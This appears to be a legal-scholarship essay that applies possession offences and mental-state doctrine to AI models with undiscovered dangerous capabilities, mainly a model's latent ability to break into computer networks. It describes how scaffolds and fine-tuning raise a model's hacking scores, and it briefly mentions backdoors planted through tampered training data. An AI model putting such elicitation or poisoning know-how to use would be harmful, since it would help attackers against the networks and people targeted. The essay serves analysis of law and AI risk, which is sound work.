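# Knowing possession and mental-state requirements as a model for latent AI capabilities

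## Possession offences, mental states and undiscovered capabilities

A possession offence is the crime of having a prohibited thing under one's control, whether or not one uses it. Examples include possessing illegal drugs, explosives or unregistered machine guns. Most possession offences require proof of what the accused knew, because people carry, store and inherit objects they have never examined. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court required proof that a rifle's owner knew of the features that made it a machine gun. Some regulatory offences, however, can lead to conviction without proof of knowledge.

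Legislators have begun to propose similar bans for artificial intelligence. If possessing a dangerous AI model were an offence, the guilt of a developer who did not know of the danger would depend on which mental state the law required, and about which fact. A rifle's owner can have a gunsmith examine it, but a developer learns what a model can do mainly by testing it, and tests miss some capabilities.

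### The parts of a crime

A crime normally requires both an outward element, such as having a pistol, and a mental state, which lawyers call *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". Early common law required little more than a blameworthy choice. *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020), a law review article, traces how this single requirement became several, and how courts came to classify most crimes as "general intent" or "specific intent", labels that critics have long found vague.

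The *Model Penal Code* replaced those labels with four defined mental states. The American Law Institute published this model statute in 1962, and many US states have copied parts of it. Under the Code, prosecutors must prove one of the four mental states for each material element of the offence, meaning each element that bears on the harm the law aims to prevent. The treatise section *§ 12.04 Model Penal Code* calls this an "elemental approach".

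A statute against possessing machine guns has two elements: the accused had control of an object, and the object was a machine gun. A man may know that there is a rifle in his cupboard but not that it fires automatically, in which case he has knowledge about only the first element. An item's character is the set of features that make it prohibited, such as the rifle's ability to fire automatically. With AI models, the argument will mostly be about character, because a company that has trained a model and stores it on its own servers can hardly deny knowing that it has the model.

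The table sets out the Code's four mental states, along with strict liability. Its example is a traveller whose closed suitcase contains a pistol, under a hypothetical law against carrying one.

| Mental state about the contents | What it means | The traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Knowing, believing or hoping that the fact is so | Takes the suitcase in the hope that it holds a pistol |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the fact is so, or that it is highly probable, unless one actually believes that it is not so | Watched a friend pack the pistol and would rather the friend had not |
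| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Suspects a weapon, because a stranger is paying far too much, and carries the suitcase anyway |
| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Takes the same suitcase for the same fee and never wonders about it |
| Strict liability | No mental state about the contents is necessary | Bought the suitcase new from a good shop, with the pistol hidden in the lining |

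For conduct and results, as opposed to circumstances like the contents of a suitcase, purpose means having the thing as one's conscious object. A reckless traveller differs from a negligent one in having seen the risk. For both, the Code requires a "gross deviation" from the standard of a law-abiding or reasonable person, which is much worse than the carelessness that would lose a civil lawsuit.

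Legislatures often define an offence without naming a mental state. The Code then requires recklessness, and proof of knowledge or purpose also suffices because a more culpable state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. A ban on carrying pistols that names no mental state would therefore cover the first three travellers in the table but not the other two. If a statute names a mental state without distinguishing among the elements, the Code applies it to all of them unless the legislature plainly meant otherwise. Under a ban on "knowingly" possessing a machine gun, the prosecution must therefore prove that the accused knew he had the object and knew it was a machine gun. The Code reserves strict liability, which it calls absolute liability, for minor infractions and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended to impose it.

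A mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the mental state that the offence requires, but a mistake about the law usually is not. A developer that knew its model could break into computer networks, but did not know that a statute prohibited possessing such models, would have no defence based on that ignorance. It might have a defence if it had reasonably relied on an official interpretation of the law that later proved wrong, but it would have to prove that reliance.

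The Code's provisions bind a court only if a legislature has adopted them, and US federal courts and English courts have their own rules. The Code's definitions are still the most convenient vocabulary for separating an offence into its elements.

### Abilities that nobody wrote in

Unlike a suitcase, an AI model can't simply be opened to see what it contains. A model consists of billions of numbers or more, called weights, which an automated training process adjusts until the model performs well on large amounts of data. Developers do not program its abilities individually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that nobody planned and that appear as a model trains. Even someone who knew every detail of how a developer was training a model would struggle to forecast them. Researchers also can't reliably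 identify a model's abilities by examining its finished weights, since they often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output.

A model may have a latent capability, which is something the trained model can be brought to do that its developer has not yet observed or recognised. Developers look for such capabilities through elicitation, which uses prompting, tools and further training to find out what a model can do. A tester might ask the model to work through a problem in steps, or connect it to a command line and let it retry after failures. The software that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts is called a scaffold or harness. Further training on examples from a particular field is called fine-tuning, and it changes the weights themselves, usually by a small amount compared with the original training.

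Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says developers should aim to measure what a model could do after roughly as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. Another developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), similarly describes testing a version of the model prepared with the tools and scaffolding that an attacker might use. But the Google DeepMind paper acknowledges that this effort has "no clear boundary", because there is always some further way to improve a model's performance. It adds that a technique discovered after release may reveal that a developer released a model without sufficient safeguards. To show how much new techniques can improve performance, it cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by giving the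 model tools and having it reason in steps.

A test score therefore describes a model together with the methods used to elicit its capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Bengio and colleagues add that when red-teamers, who look for dangerous behaviour, find no risk, this does not show that the risk is low, especially if they had limited access or resources.

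### The running case

Suppose a law forbids possessing an AI model that can break into well-defended computer networks unaided. The law doesn't specify a mental state, so we can apply each possible mental-state requirement to it. A developer trains a model, tests it and finds no such ability. The developer then publishes a copy of the weights for anyone to download. Eight months later, outside researchers use better tools and a little more training to obtain the ability from those same weights, which the developer has had all along.

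Both the case and the law in it are hypothetical. As of early December 2026, no general offence of possessing a model with a dangerous capability appears to be in force anywhere. The closest is a narrow offence in section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which covers possessing a thing, including a computer program, "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images. The accused has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the thing was. The Home Office stated in its factsheet on the Act that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimise models to create such images. In late August, the official statute database still listed the section, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, as not yet in force.

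Broader proposals are still bills. The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid possessing systems with certain "precursor" traits. It had not passed when Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) criticised it in November. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that would create new criminal offences, but it is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills rarely become law.

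Models can plainly have the kind of ability that the statute prohibits, even if the statute itself is fanciful. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 was the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, built by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, though a simulation is easier than a break-in at a well-defended company.

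Better tools can also change what the same weights achieve. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison on 89 command-line tasks in which a single model's pass rate ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the harness. The gain was much smaller in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), where one fixed model solved 15 of 33 hacking challenges with the best single scaffold and 19 when several scaffolds shared their findings. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a software engineering benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

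Outsiders with modest means can do the further training as well. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes how an independent team of seven trained existing models with downloadable weights further for cybersecurity. Averaged over three models, the success rate rose by 23.76% on CyberGym, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, and by 10.49% on a pool of hacking challenges. One of the team's stated aims was to expose capabilities that "remain latent or weakened" in such models. It is debatable whether this training counts as light, since the programme ran from building the data to evaluation. It is also hard to tell how far such training uncovers an ability and how far it creates one, which affects whether the original developer already possessed it.

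Outsiders who try to draw out a model's undiscovered capabilities do not always succeed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that training the open-weight model gpt-oss specifically to solve hacking challenges barely improved its scores. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to train away, and it had already been trained extensively to work as an agent. Most of its remaining failures were general ones unrelated to hacking. A developer who trains a model hard in this way and still finds no hidden ability has some evidence that the ability is absent, though not proof.

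Five versions of the developer differ in what they did and thought before the outsiders' discovery. The weights are identical in all five.

- The knowing developer saw the model break into a well-defended test network during development. Its later, official tests used weaker tools and found nothing.
- The warned developer ran routine tests and found nothing. A specialist then told it that the ability was probably there and that a fuller set of tests would show it. It cancelled those tests.
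- The cursory developer spent an afternoon putting questions to the model, without tools or further training, and stopped when no ability appeared.
- The careful developer ran the best tests available at the time, with good tools, fine-tuning and outside experts. They found nothing.
- The unaware developer tested the model's writing and arithmetic. It never considered whether the model could attack a network.

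Since the law in the case names no mental state, a court following the Code would ask whether each developer was at least reckless about the model's character. A company can be the accused because the Code's "person" includes corporations, though it is difficult to determine what a company knows. The knowing developer is guilty. The warned developer very probably is too, because it heard that the risk was substantial and kept the model anyway. The cursory developer's guilt depends on what it thought of its own tests. If it realised that they were too weak to detect the ability, it may have consciously disregarded the risk. If it thought they were adequate, it was at most negligent.

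The careful developer presumably knows that even the best tests can miss something, so it is aware of some risk. But a prosecutor would struggle to show that the remaining risk was substantial and unjustifiable, or that keeping the model after such tests was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding developer behaves. The unaware developer also avoids liability under a recklessness rule, though for a less creditable reason: it cannot consciously disregard a risk it never thought of. It is therefore safer from conviction than the warned developer, and possibly safer than the cursory one, which at least ran a test. It could be liable under a negligence rule if a reasonable developer would have thought to ask about network attacks. To convict the careful developer as well, the legislature would have to impose strict liability.

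## When a dormant capability counts as possessing the prohibited thing

The five developers' states of mind matter only if each of them possessed a prohibited model during the eight months before the outsiders' discovery. A prosecutor would have to prove that the developer controlled the weights and that those weights were already a model that could break into networks.

### Control of the weights

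A criminal law textbook from Open Textbooks distinguishes two forms of possession. A person has actual possession of an item on or very near their body, and constructive possession of an item in some other place under their control, such as their house or car. Several people can possess the same item at once. A developer usually keeps its model weights on servers, often rented ones, so its possession is constructive. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Brooks* (1974), a drugs case, Lord Diplock said that people possess whatever they know to be in their custody or under their physical control, a definition that fits both forms.

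Criminal law normally punishes acts, and having a thing is not a bodily movement. Section 2.01(4) of the Model Penal Code therefore treats possession as an act if the holder "knowingly procured or received the thing possessed", or was aware of controlling it for long enough to have been able to get rid of it. Someone who finds a stranger's pistol in their bag has not committed the act when they find it, but has if they keep it for a week.

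Whether a dormant capability counts depends largely on what "the thing" is. Hawaii enacted this provision as *Voluntary act includes possession*, a section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes. The official commentary treats the thing possessed as the physical object and leaves its qualities to the mental-state requirement. In 2000 a Hawaii court divided a firearms charge in this way. The accused had to know that he had the object, but recklessness was enough for the qualities that made it illegal. On this approach, all five developers commit the act of possession because they know they have the weights.

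New Jersey's model jury instruction, *Possession* (2018), defines possession more strictly, requiring knowing control of the item "accompanied by a knowledge of its character". Under that definition, a developer unaware of the dormant capability possesses the weights but not a prohibited model. The difference can decide a case when a legislature creates an offence with no separate mental-state requirement, because the prosecution must still prove possession, including any knowledge that is part of its definition.

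### The box that was supposed to hold scent

English judges faced this problem in *Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968), which reached the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Police had stopped Reginald Warner's van and found one parcel of scent bottles and another of 20,000 amphetamine tablets. Warner said he had collected both from under the counter of a café where he regularly picked up scent, and had assumed both held scent. The trial judge told the jury that control of the parcel was enough to convict and that ignorance of its contents could only reduce the sentence. The jury convicted him in three minutes, according to Lord Reid, and he received two years in prison.

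Four of the five Law Lords held that the drugs statute required no guilty mind, but a majority of three held that the word "possession" itself implied some knowledge. Lord Pearce explained most fully how much. A person does not possess something that someone else slipped into their bag unnoticed. A person who knowingly holds a parcel presumably possesses its contents too, but can cast doubt on this with evidence that they were completely mistaken about what kind of thing was inside. A mistake about the contents' qualities is not enough. Someone who reasonably believes that their heroin tablets are aspirin still possesses heroin, and Lord Pearce thought the same would be true if they took the tablets for sweets. But he thought scent and tablets might be different enough in kind to acquit someone who believed a parcel of tablets contained scent.

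The excuse failed if the holder suspected something was wrong and did not check at once, or had the right to open the parcel and did not do so at the first opportunity. The majority concluded that the trial judge had misdirected the jury but upheld the conviction because the evidence against Warner was so strong that a properly directed jury would have convicted him anyway.

Lord Guest, who disagreed with the majority about possession, called the distinction metaphysical. He could not see how a man who knew he had a parcel could fail to possess what was in it. If the prosecution had to prove that the man knew the contents existed, Lord Guest saw no reason not to require proof that he knew their quality too. Lord Pearce partly conceded the point, accepting that a large enough difference in quality becomes a difference in kind, and left juries to decide when.

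A latent capability could be compared to something in a box or to the strength of a tablet. Some hidden features of a model do resemble the contents of a box. For example, a model may have memorised a dangerous document that a user can extract word for word. An outsider who tampered with the training data may also have planted a hidden behaviour, much as a smuggler might hide a packet in a stranger's luggage.

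The ability to break into networks is harder to see this way, because nobody can remove it from the weights and leave the rest intact, and it draws on the same programming and fault-finding skills that the developer trained the model to have. A developer that knows its model is good at programming but is wrong about how good is in much the same position as the person with the supposed aspirin. It would have a better argument if it had trained a narrow model to forecast the weather and the model turned out to be a capable hacker. Developers of general-purpose models can seldom make that argument, since a model sold as able to do almost anything is rarely different in kind from what its developer believed it to be.

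If the capability counts as a quality of the model, *Warner* gives none of the five developers a defence. If it counts as part of the model's contents, the result depends on whether they checked for it. The warned developer had reason for suspicion and did not check. The unaware developer had every right to test the model but never did, and the cursory developer barely tested it. The careful developer tested as thoroughly as anyone then could and found nothing prohibited. Lord Pearce's rule assumes that opening a parcel reveals what is inside, but testing a model may not reveal all its capabilities. The rule works better for a cloud company that stores a customer's encrypted weights. Like the paid warehouse-keeper whom Lord Wilberforce discussed in the House of Lords, the company has no right to inspect the contents and so does not possess them.

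Parliament replaced the statute in 1971, and the courts later simplified the test. In *R v McNamara* (1988), a man carrying a box of 20 kilograms of cannabis resin said he had thought it held pornographic or pirated videos. The Court of Appeal held that the prosecution had to prove that he knew he controlled the box, that he knew it contained something, and that the contents were in fact the drug. Any innocent explanation then had to be raised as a defence under section 28 of the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. The defence covers people who neither knew, suspected nor had reason to suspect that they had a controlled drug, according to the Law Gazette's report of *R v Lambert* (2001). In *Lambert*, the House of Lords held that making the accused prove this defence violates the presumption of innocence, according to a summary by LCCSA, an association of criminal defence solicitors. The accused should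 only have to put forward evidence of ignorance, which the prosecution must then disprove.

*McNamara* suits AI models better than *Warner* does, because a court can apply it without deciding whether an ability is a content or a quality. Every developer knows that its weights contain abilities of some sort. If one of them is the prohibited ability, the developer possesses it, and the court then considers what the developer suspected or had reason to suspect.

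### Guns that do not fire yet

Warner's tablets were already amphetamine when the police found them, but the developer's weights did not break into anything until outsiders had worked on them. American gun law has dealt with a similar problem in weapons that need work before they fire in the prohibited way.

The National Firearms Act defines a machine gun as a weapon that shoots, is designed to shoot, or "can be readily restored to shoot" automatically. In *United States v. Woodlan*, restoring the gun took two minutes. In *United States v. Dodson*, which the legal database vLex quotes, it took 90 minutes with common equipment and widely available parts.

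Two appeals in 2006 concerned the same model of rifle, which a dealer had made by welding together halves of M-14s that the military had cut up with a torch. In the Ninth Circuit case, government examiners had made an identical rifle fire automatically in 45 minutes, using a hand grinder, a drill press and files. The owner's expert said a further weld would bring the total to about two hours, which the court held was still "readily". In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. One TRW, Model M14, 7.62 Caliber Rifle*, the court assumed the work would take six hours and reached the same result. One judge dissented, saying that four to six hours of an expert gunsmith's time was too much.

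Of these cases, the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Smith* (1973) involved the longest restoration. The barrel of a Thompson submachine gun was welded shut, and reopening it would have taken about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. The court upheld Smith's conviction for possessing the gun. *Smith* is the best precedent here for a criminal offence because the two rifle cases of 2006 were civil actions to confiscate a weapon, in which the government had a much lighter burden of proof.

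The Sixth Circuit contrasted the rifle in its case with guns from a museum collection that a lower court had refused to treat as machine guns. Restoring those guns would have taken from four to more than thirty hours and required tools costing up to $65,000, as well as essential parts that nobody could find in the United States. The work might also have ruined the guns or injured whoever fired them.

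The Gun Control Act has a similar phrase, covering any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered whether those words could cover kits of parts for building a pistol at home. In a government test, a person built a working gun from one such kit in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube, without having seen the kit before. The statute expressly includes starter guns, which an untrained person can convert in less than an hour, so the Court reasoned that it must also include a kit that takes no more time, effort or skill.

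The Court admitted that its reasoning had limits, but declined to decide how incomplete a kit could be and still fall under the statute. It compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until no heap is left. The challengers had argued that the statute covered no kits at all, so the Court needed only one covered kit to reject their claim. The case also concerned licences, records and background checks for people who make and sell guns, and did not decide whether anyone was guilty of possessing one.

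The part of the Court's argument that relies on purpose does not carry over to AI models. The justices reasoned that people use the name of a manufactured thing for an unfinished version when its purpose is obvious, as when they call a flat-pack table still in its box a "table". The "Buy Build Shoot" kit's name made its purpose obvious. They added that industrial tools that happen to fire projectiles are not weapons under the statute. A general-purpose model is more like the industrial tool, because its developer built it to do many things, but not to break into networks. A legislature that wants to cover latent capabilities therefore has to write a rule about what people could make the model do, rather than about its design or purpose.

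### The cost of bringing an ability out

The Sixth Circuit collected eight factors that courts had used to decide whether restoration was "ready". Each has a rough counterpart for a model.

| Factor | For a gun | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours of work | Days or weeks of prompting, building tools and training |
| Ease | Difficulty of the work | Number of approaches that fail before one succeeds |
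| Expertise | A gunsmith's skills | Skills in machine learning and network security |
| Equipment | Drill press, welding gear | Rented processors, a scaffold |
| Availability | Whether missing parts are on sale | Whether suitable training data and tools are public |
| Expense | Price of parts and labour | Price of computing, data and staff |
| Scope | How much of the gun has to change | Amount of further training compared with the original training |
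| Feasibility | Whether the work ruins the gun | Whether the training ruins other abilities that the model needs |

Together these make up the elicitation cost: the money, skill, data and time that a competent outsider would need to obtain the ability from the weights. A statute could set a ceiling and treat any model with a lower elicitation cost as having the ability, but the ceiling would have to suit the object. The court gave the example that ten hours and $500 might count as a ready restoration for a car but not for a skateboard. Similarly, a few thousand dollars of further training is trivial compared with the cost of building a leading model, though it might be a large sum for a hobbyist.

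Scope is the most important factor in separating an ability that was already there from one that the outsiders created. With enough data and computing power, someone could turn almost any model into a dangerous one, just as a machinist with enough steel and time could make a machine gun out of a bicycle. One way to judge how much the original weights contributed is to repeat the same work on an ordinary public model. If that model ends up equally capable, most of the ability came from the work. However, this comparison can mislead when several public models share a latent ability, because each developer could cite the others' models to argue that its own weights contributed little.

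The choice of verb matters too. In the Ninth Circuit, the rifle's owner argued that making it automatic would not "restore" anything, since the dealer had sold it as a semi-automatic. The judges replied that both halves had come from machine guns. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) says that people who modify someone else's model can make it riskier by removing its safety features or by improving its capabilities. Removing safeguards restores an ability the model had before, while training it to do something new is closer to conversion. A statute on latent capabilities would need a verb that covers both, such as "modified" in the US bill to ban superintelligence, which uses the phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit".

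A more serious weakness of elicitation cost as a legal test is that it changes while the weights stay the same. Suppose that on the day of publication only a specialist team with a large budget could have brought out the ability. Six months later, someone releases a free scaffold that lets a competent programmer do it in a weekend. The elicitation cost is now below any sensible ceiling, although the developer has done nothing since publication.

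A mild form of this problem has come up in gun law. The Supreme Court noted that when Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, few individuals could afford the equipment to make reliable guns at home, and that 3D printing and reinforced polymers have since changed this. But those technologies mostly led companies to sell new products, which they could have checked against the law first. An AI developer can't check a model against techniques that don't exist yet.

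A legislature could measure the effort needed to elicit a capability only once, at release, using the techniques public at the time. Developers would then know whether their model was legal, but it would stay legal even if later techniques let anyone turn it into a weapon. Continuous measurement would reflect the current danger, but developers would have to follow every advance in elicitation anywhere. Williams and colleagues doubt that original developers can predict the risks of every possible modification. Continuous measurement is fair only if a developer has a chance to respond after the required effort falls, which depends on when possession begins and how a developer can end it.

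### Beginning and ending possession

Under the Model Penal Code's wording, the period for giving up a thing starts when the holder becomes aware of controlling it. If the thing is the weights, as the Hawaii commentary implies, the period started when training finished and ended long before anyone knew of the ability. If possession requires knowledge of the item's character, as in New Jersey, the careful and unaware developers start to possess a prohibited model only when they learn of the outsiders' results, and they then have a "sufficient period" to give it up. That might be an hour for a pistol, but a company would need longer to confirm the finding and trace every copy. It would therefore be better for a statute to state the period in days, as some AI laws already do for reporting incidents.

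Brief control may not count as possession. New Jersey courts instruct jurors, when the facts call for it, that possession can't be merely "fleeting". Training a model produces a series of intermediate versions, and a developer that overwrites one within the hour has hardly possessed it in this sense.

Good intentions are less reliable protection. In *Warner*, Lord Pearce said that the drugs statute prohibited possession even by a volunteer carrying medicine from the chemist to a patient, unless an exemption applied. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, by contrast, protects someone who takes a drug to hand it to a person entitled to have it, as long as they act as soon as possible. Without a comparable exemption, the outside researchers in the running case would be the most obvious offenders, because they have the weights, the tools and full knowledge of what the model can do. A developer that kept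 a copy to study the problem would also need one.

Deleting every copy of a model is the clearest way to end possession, but developers keep backups and may have given copies to cloud providers and testing partners. A forgotten backup still counts if a court follows *Regina v Martindale* (1986), where Lord Lane held that possession does not depend on the holder's memory, because otherwise a defendant's guilt would depend on how good his memory was.

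In *R v Porter* (2006), a man had deleted indecent images of children from his computers, and the Court of Appeal held that people no longer possess images they can't retrieve. It added that possession could depend on the person's skills and software, so an expert with a recovery program might still control files that an ordinary user could not recover. The careful developer could use this reasoning for the period before the discovery. If nobody had the technique for reaching the ability, the developer arguably did not control it, even though it controlled the weights. The analogy is imperfect because Porter had tried to put the images beyond his reach, while the developer had never tried to do the same with the ability.

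A developer might retrain the model to remove the ability instead of deleting the model. The gun cases suggest that this can work, but only if the change is hard to reverse. The Sixth Circuit described an earlier decision in which another appeals court rejected the government's rule that a machine gun always remains a machine gun. But welding the barrel shut was not enough in *Smith*, and neither was cutting the M-14s in half. A retrained model would similarly remain prohibited if an outsider could easily restore the ability. The developer would also have to delete the old weights, since retraining produces a new version and leaves the original file unchanged.

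Restricting access, for example by moving the weights to a secure server that five employees can use, makes theft and misuse less likely, but it does not end possession, because the company still controls the weights. A legislature that wanted to encourage this response would have to license it, as drug laws authorise pharmacists to keep drugs that are illegal for others to possess.

None of these steps would bring back the copies that the developer in the running case has already published. The developer could comply with the ban by taking down its download page and deleting its own files. It would then no longer possess the model in any ordinary sense, since it has no control over copies on strangers' computers. The danger would be almost the same as before, and the ban would apply mainly to people who downloaded the model, many of whom may never hear of the discovery.

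## Knowing what the item is

Under most possession offences, a developer that controls a prohibited model is guilty only if it knew what the model was. The leading US federal authority is *Staples v. United States* (1994), which concerned a rifle that someone had altered internally.

### The altered rifle

Police and federal agents found the rifle, an AR-15, when they searched Harold Staples's home. The AR-15 is the civilian version of the military's M-16 and normally fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. Many M-16 parts fit it, so the manufacturer adds a metal stop that prevents a military selector switch from turning to automatic fire. Someone had filed away the stop on Staples's rifle and fitted an M-16 switch, hammer, disconnector and trigger. Agents testified that the rifle fired more than one shot per pull in a test.

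Prosecutors charged Staples with possessing an unregistered machine gun, a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years. He testified that the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it. He said it barely worked as a semi-automatic, and he often had to eject the empty case and load the next round by hand. He asked the judge to instruct the jury that the government had to prove he "knew that the gun would fire fully automatically". The judge refused, and told the jurors it was enough that Staples knew he had a dangerous device of a kind the law was likely to regulate. They convicted him, and he received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

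The Supreme Court overturned the conviction by seven votes to two. Justice Thomas, writing for five of the seven, held that the government had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Staples knew of the features that made his rifle a machine gun.

The statute named no mental state. Thomas interpreted it in light of the common law, which ordinarily requires defendants to know the facts that make their conduct illegal, and he found no sign that Congress had meant to drop that requirement. The government argued that guns are so plainly dangerous that owners must find out at their own risk whether the law covers them, as *United States v. Balint* (1922) had required of people who sold drugs. Thomas replied that Americans have long owned guns lawfully, that about half of American homes contained one, and that in most states buying a rifle gave a person no more reason to expect strict regulation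 than buying a car did.

The government did not dispute that almost any semi-automatic can become automatic, through alteration or sometimes just through wear, and the change may not be visible from the outside. Under the government's reading, he noted, a person who inherited such a gun and left it in the attic could go to prison for a feature they did not know it had. The ten-year sentence also counted against this reading, because the early offences with no mental-state requirement had mostly carried fines or short jail terms.

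Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice O'Connor, agreed with the result and described three levels of knowledge the law might require. An owner might have to know only that they have the object, or also that it is a dangerous weapon, or also that it has the particular characteristics that make it subject to regulation. The government had chosen the second, which would acquit someone who mistook a machine gun for a toy. Ginsburg thought this did too little to protect people whose conduct was apparently innocent, because lawful guns are often hard to tell from regulated ones.

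Justice Stevens dissented, joined by Justice Blackmun. He pointed out that Congress had required knowledge in other parts of the Act but not in this one, and that lower courts had for decades convicted owners without proof that they knew everything about their guns. In *United States v. Cowper* (1974), for example, an appeals court rejected the argument that the government had to prove the owner knew his weapon was automatic. Stevens also thought the majority's concern for gun owners in general was misplaced, because Staples's gun was a semi-automatic that was "readily convertible into a machinegun", and only about 15% of American guns were semi-automatic. In his view, anyone who knew they had such a weapon knew enough to have a duty to check it.

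Thomas answered that whether a semi-automatic was "readily convertible" made no difference under the statute. The parties assumed that nearly all semi-automatics could be converted, so every owner of one would have the guilty mind.

Developers are in much the same position as those owners. Nearly every developer of a capable general-purpose model knows that someone with enough data and computing power could make it dangerous. If that awareness counted as knowledge, the requirement would protect almost none of them. But the wording of a ban can change what a developer must know. The US bill to ban superintelligence also covers systems that people can "easily" modify to show the forbidden traits. Under such a clause, a developer that knew its model could easily be modified in this way would have the necessary knowledge, even if nobody had yet modified it. Knowing only that models can be modified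 would still not be enough.

The law in the running case, like the gun statute, specifies no mental state. A federal court following *Staples* would presume that the law requires the developer to have known of the ability. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessness would be enough, and some critics think the Court should have chosen that standard in *Staples*.

### Grenades and the register

The Supreme Court had interpreted the same section of the same Act 23 years earlier, in *United States v. Freed* (1971). Prosecutors had charged two people with possessing unregistered hand grenades and conspiring to possess them. A trial judge dismissed both charges, and the government appealed directly to the Supreme Court. The justices held that the prosecution did not have to prove that the defendants knew the grenades were unregistered. They reasoned that nobody would be surprised to learn that having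 hand grenades is not an innocent act. But Justice Brennan noted in a separate opinion that the government accepted that it had to prove the defendants knew the items were grenades.

*Staples* and *Freed* are consistent because a person can be ignorant of three different things: that they have the object, what features it has, and that the law forbids it. Staples said he did not know his rifle's features, which is a defence. The defendants in *Freed* could not rely on ignorance of the object's legal status. Ginsburg treated registration as a matter of law rather than a feature of the object because knowing whether a gun is registered is so closely tied to knowing whether it has to be that proving the first would in effect prove the second.

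Companies that store other people's files are the most likely to have an AI model without knowing it. A cloud provider, for example, may not know that a customer has uploaded model weights. A developer knows that it has its own weights and will instead dispute whether it knew what they could do. If it did know, a mistake about the law will rarely help. Suppose the ban exempted licensed models, and a developer sincerely but wrongly believed that its licence covered a new version. A court applying *Freed* would probably treat that like a mistaken belief that a grenade was registered, and convict.

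Ignorance of the law is occasionally an excuse. In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), which both sides discussed in *Staples*, the Supreme Court considered a statute against knowingly acquiring or possessing food stamps without authorisation. The Court required proof that the defendant knew the possession was unauthorised, largely because the statute would otherwise have covered many apparently innocent acts. A court might read a badly drafted AI ban the same way. If the ban forbade "knowingly possessing a model in a manner not authorised by regulation", and the regulations covered ordinary software in hundreds of pages, the court would have good reason to ask what the developer knew about them.

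### How specific the knowledge must be

Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders that act on the nervous system much as cocaine does. Federal law treats a substance as a controlled drug if it is substantially similar to one on the official schedules and is intended for human consumption. At trial, McFadden argued that the government had to prove he knew the powders' chemical structures and effects. When *McFadden v. United States* (2015) reached the Supreme Court, the government argued that it only had to show he knew the powders were illegal or regulated under some law. The Court rejected both positions and gave prosecutors two ways to prove knowledge.

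Prosecutors can show that the defendant knew the substance was a federally controlled drug, even if he didn't know which one. Thomas, again writing for the Court, gave the example of someone who distributes a white powder for a drug organisation and knows that it is on the schedules, but not what it is. Alternatively, prosecutors can show that the defendant knew what the substance was, even if he didn't know that the law controlled it. An example is a dealer who knows he is selling heroin but doesn't know that heroin is on the schedules.

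Chief Justice Roberts did not accept the second route. He argued that a person can know exactly what is in a bottle without knowing that it is controlled, and that the statute requires knowledge of that as well. As an example, he asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, was a controlled substance. The answer is hydrocodone. Rory Little, who analysed the decision for SCOTUSblog, called this disagreement small "but not unimportant".

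McFadden had relied on *Staples*, but the two statutes are worded differently. The gun law defines a machine gun by what it does, so an owner has to know what the gun does. The drug law forbids dealing in "a controlled substance", so a dealer who knows that a powder is controlled has the required knowledge.

Suppose a developer's staff are sure that a model is dangerous but can't say how. Several testers have found its answers alarming, each for a different reason. The law in the running case covers only the ability to break into well-defended networks unaided, so this general alarm is not knowledge of the model's character. Similarly, the Court held that it was not enough for McFadden to know that his powders were regulated somehow. Proof that the staff knew of a different danger, such as the model's skill at explaining how to make poisons, would not help the prosecution either.

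The result would change if the legislature banned any model with an ability on an official list. Suppose a government laboratory told the developer that its model had one of six listed abilities, but didn't say which one for security reasons. Like the person with the white powder, the developer would be guilty if it kept the model. This will be uncommon, because people usually discover an ability by testing for it and so know which one they have found.

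Developers are more likely to know the facts and miss their legal significance. Engineers might watch a model break into a network without having heard of the ban, and under the second route in *McFadden* their ignorance would not matter. They might also know of the ban but disagree about whether the network was "well-defended". If the network had current software and a security team watching it, the developer could hardly avoid conviction by saying it had never thought of the network as well-defended. If the network was more ordinary, the developer might honestly believe that the model did not meet the legal description. A legislature could avoid much of this argument by naming a test that the model must not pass.

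### Canada, Australia and Britain

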